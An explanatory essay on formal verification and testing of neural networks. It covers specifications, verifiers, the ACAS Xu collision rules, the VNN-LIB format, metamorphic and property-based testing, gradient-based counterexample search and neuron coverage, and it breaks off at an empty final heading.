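# Mathematical models, formal testing and verification in building responsible AI systems

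## What it means to verify a system that learned its behaviour

Formal verification means proving or disproving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for all inputs in a defined set. Chip makers and software companies have relied on it for years; *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as users. Applying it to machine learning is newer and harder. Programmers write the instructions that determine what ordinary software does. The behaviour of a machine-learning system depends instead on a large set of numbers that no person chose, because a training procedure fitted them to data.

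Wing describes several things people want from responsible AI: it should do the right thing (reliability), do no harm (safety) and produce unbiased outcomes (fairness), and it should be clear who or what is responsible for an outcome (accountability). Some of these are easier to state mathematically than others. Parts of reliability and safety translate fairly directly into statements about inputs and outputs. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, some of them incompatible. Accountability depends mostly on people and institutions, and a proof can contribute little to it beyond evidence. Wing also doubts that transparency or ethics will ever be fully formalised, and concludes that people can verify only the properties of AI that they can formalise.

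### A network as arithmetic

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU layer with weight matrix A and bias vector b therefore maps an input x to ReLU(Ax + b).

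Training supplies the weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works backwards through the layers to adjust each weight and bias a little, and repeats. At no point does anyone write a line of code that states what the network should do. Two toy networks in the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, make the consequence visible. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output y. The first computes

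h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

Since h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever its sign, y is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. A patient reader can see this from the weights. The second network has the same shape and different weights:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07.

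For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the system returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum function, but finding out how large its errors are, and where they occur, takes some work.

### What a test settles and what a proof settles

Suppose a user needs the second network to stay within 0.1 of the true maximum whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. A requirement precise enough for a proof or a program to check is called a specification. Two of Bollig's three input pairs fall in this range, and the network passes on both. But each test checks only one of the infinitely many allowed pairs.

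A proof can cover many inputs at once. Wherever x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the third unit outputs zero and the other two pass their sums through unchanged, so the network reduces to a linear formula whose error is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. Over that half of the square, the error ranges from 0.07 down to −0.006, so the requirement holds for every input there and further tests would add nothing. The requirement fails for some inputs in the other half. At (10, 0), for example, the network returns 10.853, but the maximum is 10. An allowed input that breaks the specification is called a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the requirement. The failing inputs make up slightly under 4 per cent of the square, so twenty random tests would miss them all almost half the time.

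*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a specification as a pair of conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. Verification means proving that for every input x that meets the input condition, the network's output f(x) meets the output condition. In one of the paper's examples, turning a single pixel green in a dashboard photograph changes a classifier's answer from red traffic light to green. The altered photograph is a counterexample to the requirement that tiny changes to an input should not change the answer, and a test on the original photograph would not have revealed it.

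A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Complete verifiers usually search for a violation. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, explains that these verifiers write the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints and pass it to a solver. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. Solving quickly becomes slow as networks grow. Incomplete verifiers use a coarser description that covers everything the network can do and some things it cannot. They handle larger networks but sometimes fail to confirm a true property.

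Of the two qualities, soundness is the one users need most, because without it the answer "proved" guarantees nothing. Soundness is also easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. The useful measure of a sound verifier is therefore how many questions it settles.

### The three models behind a proof

A verifier works on descriptions, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three that any proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. In the toy example, the system was the formula for y, the environment was the square from 0 to 10, and the property was the tolerance of 0.1. The proof that the property holds on half the square is mathematically valid, but it would be of no use to someone whose sensor sometimes gives a reading of 12, or whose task needs a tolerance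 of 0.01.

Modelling the system is harder than it looks, even though the weights of a finished network can be read directly. Some systems go on learning after release, and a proof about their weights no longer applies once the weights change. A large network may also have to be simplified to make a proof feasible, which can introduce errors.

The environment is a harder problem. In the classic successes of formal verification, engineers could prove a system safe whatever its surroundings did, within a few constraints. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allowed for everything would then produce so many impossible accidents that its output would be useless. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) draws the same contrast between traditional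 software, which is correct relative to a fixed and known machine, and a robot, whose designers know its surroundings only in part. It suggests proving that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which is a more modest claim and perhaps a practical one.

For learned systems, Wing would also state explicitly what data the system is assumed to meet. The property needs to hold only for the data distributions the world is likely to produce, but describing those distributions requires much the same assumptions that went into building the network, so the process is close to circular. Wing suggests either checking the description of the data separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there. The property is often harder to write down than either the system or the data.

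A model can easily diverge from the system it describes, even in a setting much better defined than traffic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system, using a detailed formal model of a RISC-V computer. They then ran 77 test programs on three reference implementations of the machine and compared the results with the model. The comparison revealed 35 discrepancies. Most were minor, but the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while the disk of one reference machine could reorder them. The proofs relied on this ordering, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to correct the model and redo the affected proofs.

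### The precedent of ordinary software

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as an abstract specification prescribes. They used a proof assistant, software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. They divided the proof by function, with conditions that must hold before and after each function runs, and relied on more than 150 invariants, facts that every kernel operation preserves. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through ordinary use and a port to another processor. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects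 in every class of code that the proof left out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof doesn't cover, including hand-written assembly, start-up code and the hardware. A proof also can't show that the specification is what users wanted, because their expectations are informal, as Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4*.

CompCert did the same for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, Leroy (2009) proved each translation pass separately, then combined the proofs to show that the compiled code behaves as the source prescribes. In an independent test, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) fed randomly generated programs to 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert's unproved front end and in its description of the PowerPC processor, which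 lacked a limit on the size of a number. Six CPU-years of testing found no errors in the proved middle of CompCert, although all the other compilers had errors in that part. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced the compiler's qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

The standard objection to formal verification used to be the labour it takes, but that objection is losing force. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6's 6,657 lines in 102 days. AI agents wrote most of the proofs under their direction, and a proof assistant checked them. The work cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus server rental. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, on a page published by the project behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026).

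Making proofs easier to produce is not enough to extend verification from programs such as seL4 and CompCert to learned systems. Both programs had a specification of everything they were meant to do. No such specification exists for a network that tells dogs from cats, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Both programs were also divided into parts with known purposes, which the provers used to decide what to prove about each part. A unit in the middle of a trained network has weights but no stated task. In the second toy network above, for example, it is hard to say what h₁ is for.

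Repair also differs for learned systems. When the seL4 team found a defect, they changed the faulty lines of code and adjusted the proof. A counterexample for a network doesn't identify a line to change, and Wing leaves open whether to fix the network, amend the property or collect new data. Retraining can shift any of the weights, and then the proof has to start again. Scale adds to the difficulty. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the networks in the field's main verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million weights and biases, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

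Researchers have responded by proving narrower properties, such as that small changes to an input do not change the answer, that certain features have no influence on the output, or that similar inputs get similar outputs. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review of the field, finds that they generally do not attempt to prove a network functionally correct in the sense that seL4 is. Most of this work also covers only the network itself. Dolcetti and colleagues found few attempts to verify the steps that prepare its data or the larger system that acts on its answers.

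## Turning a requirement into a mathematical statement

Most of the requirements that researchers prove about neural networks share one form:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

Here f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ is the condition the output must meet. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) pairs this form with the question verifiers work on in practice, which is whether X contains a counterexample, an x that makes ψ(f(x)) false. Sometimes ψ must also depend on the input. In the toy example above, the output had to be within a tolerance of the larger of the two inputs.

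Writing a specification therefore comes down to choosing X and ψ. The four kinds of property below show how much those choices can vary.

### Local robustness

Local robustness means that every input within a small distance of a given one receives the same classification. For a given input x₀ and a distance ε, the formula is

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, label(f(x)) = label(f(x₀)).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, X contains every image whose 784 pixels each lie within 0.01 of the corresponding pixel in the original. If there are ten possible labels, ψ consists of nine comparisons, each requiring the original label to score higher than one of the others, and any image in X that fails at least one comparison is a counterexample.

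*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the same name to a different formula, which requires that the output scores move by no more than a small distance δ. A network can satisfy one formula and fail the other. If it scores two labels at 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny movement in the scores can swap the labels, while a network that scores one label far above the rest can change its scores considerably without changing the label. Anyone reading that a network is "robust" needs to know which formula its developers proved.

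The distance, ε, must also be chosen. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried several distances around five inputs to one network. At one input, the largest safe distance was between 0.025 and 0.05. They expected this distance to vary between inputs, and concluded that people will have to set acceptable thresholds individually. No single ε can work for every input if a classifier gives more than one answer, because inputs close enough to the boundary between answers have neighbours on the other side.

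### A rule for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

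One of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It defines X by these ranges:

| Measurement | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within about 3.4° of straight ahead) |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | at least 3.10 radians (within about 2.4° of opposite) |
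| Aircraft's own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The condition ψ is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Every number in this property has a physical meaning that an engineer can dispute, unlike the pixel values in a robustness property.

The rule forbids only one plainly wrong answer. It does not specify which turn is right, or show whether any turn could still prevent a collision at these speeds, when the two aircraft close the gap in under a second. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to find out whether following the advice avoids collisions.

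### Monotonicity

A monotone function moves in only one direction as its input grows. An example comes from the aerospace company Collins, which built a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft parts such as bearings. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the estimator as a test problem for verifiers, with monotonicity among its requirements. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance, according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a page on the European aviation regulator's joint study with Collins. If every other input stays the same and an indicator of wear goes up, the estimated life should not go up too:

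for all x and x′ in X, if x′ shows at least as much wear as x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

The word "monotonicity" leaves open which quantity should change with which, an ambiguity that a formula removes. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) notes that in one place the term refers to the successive values of an indicator over a time window, not to how the estimate responds to that indicator.

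The formula above is global, since it covers every pair of inputs in X. To make verification practical, Kirov and colleagues replaced their global properties with local ones at points from the test data.

A local version can be much easier to check. With x₀ fixed, we can compute f(x₀) in advance, and the verifier only has to show that no input with more wear produces an estimate above f(x₀). But the local version is a weaker statement. Suppose the estimate is 400 hours at x₀, 300 hours with 10 per cent more wear and 350 hours with 20 per cent more. The local check passes because both later estimates are below 400, even though the estimate rises by 50 hours between the second input and the third.

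### Individual fairness

Suppose a bank's network decides on loans, and one of its inputs is a protected attribute such as sex. Individual fairness requires that two applicants who differ only in that attribute get the same decision:

for all x and x′ in X, if x and x′ agree on everything except the protected attribute, then decision(f(x)) = decision(f(x′)).

No single decision can violate this requirement. A refusal may look reasonable until someone runs the network again with the attribute changed and gets an approval. A verifier can recover the general form by treating two copies of the network as one larger network whose input is the pair (x, x′). Katz and colleagues used this construction for global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs produce similar scores. The construction doubles the number of ReLU units, and the search is no longer confined to the neighbourhood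 of one input. They proved global robustness only for small networks.

A broader version of individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. This takes a formula for how similar two applicants are. Choosing the formula involves decisions that mathematics can express precisely but cannot determine, such as how much income should offset a missed payment.

### VNN-LIB, a common language for properties

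VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing such properties in a file that a verifier can read. The file describes a counterexample. It lists the conditions that an input and its output would have to meet in order to break the requirement, and the verifier searches for an input that meets them all. In simplified form, the head-on collision rule looks like this, with X0 to X4 for the five measurements and Y0 for the clear-of-conflict score:

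```
(assert (and (>= X0 1500) (<= X0 1800)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.06) (<= X1 0.06)))
(assert (>= X2 3.10))
(assert (>= X3 980))
(assert (>= X4 960))
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

The last line specifies that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which is the opposite of the requirement. People who write these files have to negate the requirement themselves, and a mistake in doing so changes what the verifier's answer means. Version 1.0 files also named every input number separately. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

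*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems much more serious than length. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so the developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It also didn't define the mathematical question that a file poses, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered it correctly. Finally, it could describe only a single network with one input and one output, so it couldn't express individual fairness or compare a network before and after retraining. Users got round this limit by merging several networks into one file before verification, but the file they verified was then different from the one they would deploy.

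Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical basis in May 2026. A file can now declare several networks, give a network several inputs and outputs, and set conditions on values in its hidden layers. To express individual fairness, the file's author declares the loan network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. The assertions then require two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and lead to different decisions. The "equal-to" marking lets the verifier reuse its results about one copy for the other.

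Version 2.0 also requires the author to choose a type of number. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. An author who accepts that risk now has to say so by choosing the type "real".

Defining what a file means was harder, because VNN-LIB refers to networks stored in another format, ONNX, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore listed the information VNN-LIB requires about any network format, such as the function that a stored network computes, and defined the language relative to that list. They used Agda, a proof assistant, to check that the definition was internally consistent. ONNX itself still needs a formal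 definition, and a working group formed in 2024 to write one had announced no release date when the paper appeared.

Adoption has been quick. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every problem set in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. The verifiers could handle most of these specifications and fell back on version 1.0 when they could not.

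A VNN-LIB file still cannot express "the same property for each of these 10,000 images". Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write a requirement once, in notation close to ordinary mathematics, and attach it to a dataset. Their software then generates the individual queries.

### Requirements without a formula

A more expressive language helps only if people know what to write in it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle in camera images. To specify the network's accuracy, engineers would have to formally define every kind of road user, including pedestrians, in terms of the camera's pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry regard this as extremely difficult and possibly impossible. It would be just as difficult if programmers had written the vision software by hand.

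Requirements on language are no easier to state mathematically. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, notes that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and depends on context. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give a harmful answer, but the same sentence about the lethal dose of a drug may help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis. A condition on the answer's text alone therefore cannot separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the input may not contain the relevant facts about the reader either.

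In practice, developers use labelled examples in place of a definition. They cannot say in general which images show a pedestrian, but they can collect images in which people have marked one. Seshia and colleagues contrast such data, which give the right answer for a finite list of inputs, with a formal specification, which defines the correct behaviours for every input. Local robustness extends the label of one example to nearby images, without requiring a definition of a pedestrian. If the network has misclassified the original image, however, it can satisfy the same formula only by repeating the mistake on all the nearby images.

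The neighbourhood is a poor match for the changes cameras encounter. *Science of Safe AI* observes that research on attacks against vision systems often limits changes by a mathematical distance, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or alterations that people make to a scene. Even a slight movement of the camera can take an image out of the set. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, which is a hundred times the limit when ε is 0.01. The set also contains vast numbers of faint noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce.

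Ideally, X would contain exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody usually has a precise mathematical definition of it. Researchers usually substitute a collection of small regions around the training examples, but a proof about those regions does not cover the inputs between them.

### The embedding gap

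Even a requirement that is clear in the application can change its meaning when it is restated for a neural network. The network accepts only lists of numbers, so software has to translate the facts of the application into numbers and the network's output back into a decision. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the embedding gap.

Their example is an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which the software encodes as 0 and 1. A specification can state that the input equals 0 or 1, but every such "or" makes verification require much more computation, so most people write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. This range includes values such as 0.97, which have no meaning in the application. A proof of the property over this range also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any situation that could arise. The protected attribute in the loan example could have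 the same problem.

Closing the gap takes three proofs. The first shows that the network, as a function on numbers, has a particular property. The second shows that any network with this property, combined with the translation steps around it, meets the requirement as stated in the application's terms. The third shows that the complete program then meets its specification. Verifiers that read VNN-LIB files handle the first proof. Cordeiro and colleagues knew of only one language, Vehicle, that supported the second, by letting users include the translation steps in the specification.

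Seshia and colleagues recommend that engineers begin with the behaviour of the whole system, which is often easier to state. For the braking car, the requirement is to keep a minimum distance from other objects. From this, engineers can derive what the camera network has to get right, and in which situations. The network's specification then concerns the mistakes that could cause a crash, and no one has to define a pedestrian for every possible photograph. However, the derivation needs a model of the car and the road, which brings back the difficulty of modelling the environment.

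### Whether partial specifications are worth proving

Supporters of verification can reply that an incomplete specification can still be useful, because a proof that rules out one serious mistake has value even when other mistakes remain possible. The four examples support this to different degrees.

The reply works best for ACAS Xu. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the rules, and they learned even from the rules that networks broke. For one rule, the verifier found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five of the 36 networks tested broke it, but in this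 case the rule was wrong. The developers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

Another strength of the ACAS Xu rules is that a network cannot satisfy them all by ignoring its input and always giving the same output. One rule requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and another requires the same network to advise clear of conflict when the intruder is far away. A network with constant output is perfectly robust, monotone and fair, so a proof of any of these three properties is worth having only alongside evidence that the network is accurate.

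Monotonicity also captures its requirement fairly well, because the requirement comes from knowledge about bearings. If more wear can never lengthen a bearing's life, any counterexample with physically possible readings is a real defect in the model. The local proofs are harder to interpret. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how closely their local properties approximate the global ones.

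Engineers need to know whether a network is locally robust when x₀ is a sensor reading and ε is the sensor's known error. The property is less informative when ε is just a convenient number. *DeepSafe* (2017), which searched for robustness failures in one of the ACAS Xu networks, reports that experts on the system considered the examples it found to be border cases of little importance. The inputs did violate the formula, but the experts did not think the formula captured anything crucial there. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, Cofer (2023) accordingly expects early success with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs, and considers vision networks the hardest to verify because of their size and their requirements.

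The reply is weakest for individual fairness. The bank could satisfy the formula without any verifier by removing the protected attribute from the inputs, since the network would then receive identical inputs for two applicants who differ only in that attribute. Other inputs, such as postcode or employment history, might still reveal much of the same information. The bank could therefore prove that the attribute has no direct effect on any decision while still turning down most applicants from one group.

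## What testing and sampling can establish

A tester needs a way to tell whether an output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. For most inputs to a learned system, nobody has one, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. People can label a few thousand examples by hand, but Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that confidence in a language model often takes tests on millions of inputs, and that labellers may disagree about which answer is correct. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, mention networks that detect malicious programs, where even a security professional has trouble classifying a file without running it.

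### Testing without the right answers

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, compares a program's outputs with each other. Someone who cannot work out the sine of 2 still knows that sin(π − 2) must equal it, and can run a sine program on both inputs to see whether the results match. A metamorphic relation has the general form

for all x and x′, if r(x, x′), then s(P(x), P(x′)),

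where P is the program, r relates the two inputs and s relates the two outputs.

According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), replacing a word in a review with a synonym should not change whether a classifier labels the review positive or negative. Suppose the classifier labels "The service was quick" as positive. The testing program swaps "quick" for "fast" and runs the classifier again. If the second label is negative, at least one of the labels is wrong, though the test does not show which. Nobody has to label the reviews by hand, so the program can check this relation on millions of them.

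If the two labels agree, the tester learns much less, because both may be wrong. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A model that gives every input the same label satisfies the relation tested here, just as it satisfies robustness.

Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three older language models, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated a relation in 18 per cent of tests, and for one relation they did so in 80 per cent. The group then checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62 per cent were real faults. If that share holds throughout, the true failure rate is nearer 11 per cent. Many of the false alarms occur because a word's meaning depends on context. For example, replacing "cool" with its synonym "chilly"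 changes the meaning of "a cool film". With longer answers, a program also has to decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing, and when it gets this wrong, the test result can be wrong too.

Property-based testing starts with a property that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to look for one that violates it. The property can be a relation between outputs or a condition on a single output. It has the same form as the specifications above, but it is tested by searching for counterexamples instead of proved. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests with about a million users. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he explains that the library goes directly from properties to the implementation, so developers never have to write a full specification.

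In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) test whether a loan model is monotonic, meaning that a longer current contract does not lead to a smaller loan if nothing else changes. Each test therefore compares a pair of applicants. In their example, both applicants earn $30,000 and have no children, but the model assigns a high loan to the one with a contract length of 9 and a medium loan to the one with a contract length of 10. This violates monotonicity, even though all five examples in the training data satisfy it.

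A random generator finds such a pair only if it draws contract lengths on either side of 10 and an income between $30,000 and $50,000. To make the search depend less on luck, Sharma and Wehrheim trained a decision tree, a model made of simple if-then rules, to imitate the original model. They used a solver to find a pair for which the tree violated the property, then tried that pair on the original model. If the original model handled it correctly, they added the pair to the tree's training data and started again. On 90 models, this method was better at finding violations than ordinary property-based testing. It can still miss some, because the tree may imitate the model poorly and satisfy a property that the model violates.

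Property-based tests also find faults in the ordinary software that learned systems depend on. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read 100 Python packages, propose properties and test them with Hypothesis. One property was that random samples from the Wald distribution, which describes positive quantities, are never negative. NumPy, the standard numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples because subtracting two nearly equal numbers left mostly rounding error. The maintainers accepted a fix. But only 56 per cent of 50 sampled reports described real bugs. A property can be wrong. The agent expected a function that computes the date of Easter to always return a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that its results under the Julian calendar were intended. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems with planted bugs in 40 Python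 libraries, the best agent found 83 per cent of the bugs.

### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification is the deliberate search for a counterexample, and it establishes nothing about inputs the search did not try. For neural networks, this usually means holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input to increase the error, the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed examples.

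To falsify local robustness around an image x₀ with label c, the program needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from c. It then tries to

maximise L(f(x₀ + δ), c) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. It computes the gradient, which describes how L responds to a slight change in each pixel, and changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises L. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. It then repeats these steps from the new image, and succeeds if the label changes.

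The second toy network above is small enough that such a search can be done by hand. Its output should stay within 0.1 of the larger of its two inputs. At (3, 0.25) the network returns 3.067, so it passes with an error of 0.067. The gradient of the error there is about (0.08, −0.95), so lowering x₂ increases the error quickly. Moving to (3, 0) raises the output to 3.305, and the error of 0.305 makes this point a counterexample.

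The same search moves in the wrong direction when it starts from (3, 2). The error there is 0.049, and the gradient points towards smaller values of both inputs. A program that follows it heads for the corner (0, 0), where the error is 0.07, and can stop there without finding a counterexample. It can miss the counterexamples elsewhere in the square because a gradient only describes how the error changes close to one input.

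Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that even when a network has been trained to resist attacks, one can usually say of its answer only that "a specific attack was unable to find any" failure. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that withstood existing attacks, and others have then broken many of them with stronger ones. More computing time and more starting points make a failed search stronger evidence, but no amount of either makes it a proof.

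### Neuron coverage

A search that finds no faults would be stronger evidence if testers could show how thorough it was. In ordinary software they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. Testers can see from low coverage that they have missed some lines, such as a line that runs only for one rare input and may contain a fault. The measure is useless for a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input was enough for 100 per cent code coverage.

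They proposed neuron coverage instead. A test activates a neuron, or unit, if it makes the neuron's output exceed a chosen threshold t, and the coverage of a set of tests T is

(number of neurons that at least one test in T activates) / (number of neurons in the network).

A single random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. Pei and colleagues reasoned that the remaining neurons would go untested if the test data lacked rare combinations of features. For instance, a network might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, and an ordinary set of test photographs is unlikely to include such a face.

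DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and uses gradients to modify an unlabelled input, trying both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that were inactive before. The disagreement replaces a test oracle, since at least one of the networks must be wrong, but the program cannot detect an error that all of them share. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right into the guardrail when given a slightly darker copy.

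These results show that the search finds failures, but they do not show that coverage is why it finds them. In the toy network, a single passing test achieves full coverage at a threshold of zero, because the input (3, 2) gives all three ReLU units a positive value. Every failing input in the square leaves h₂ at zero, and coverage gives a tester no reason to try such inputs once h₂ has been active.

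Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined the effect of coverage on its own. They modified two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (which looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer), by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. For each network and attack, they measured coverage at four thresholds and computed its correlation with the share of images that caused an error, which gave 64 correlations.

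Only two of the 64 were strongly positive and 33 were negative, though most should have been strongly positive if coverage were a good guide. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 per cent without the extra term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it skewed the network's answers. In one experiment, the original images represented all ten handwritten digits equally, but after the program raised coverage by about 40 per cent, the network labelled 45 per cent of the images as an 8.

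Some of the fall in attack success was to be expected, because an algorithm with two goals usually does worse at the first. The study also counted only one kind of defect, errors that an attack provokes. Given these limits, Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, but do not call it useless. Their evidence supports that warning well. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs that ran alongside it.

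Researchers responded with more refined criteria. The most prominent is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests that produce +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the extra tests reduce the measured coverage.

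Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only tests that raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the final value is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues want researchers to judge future criteria on a wider range of faults, including programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings, but no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

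### How many clean trials support a claim

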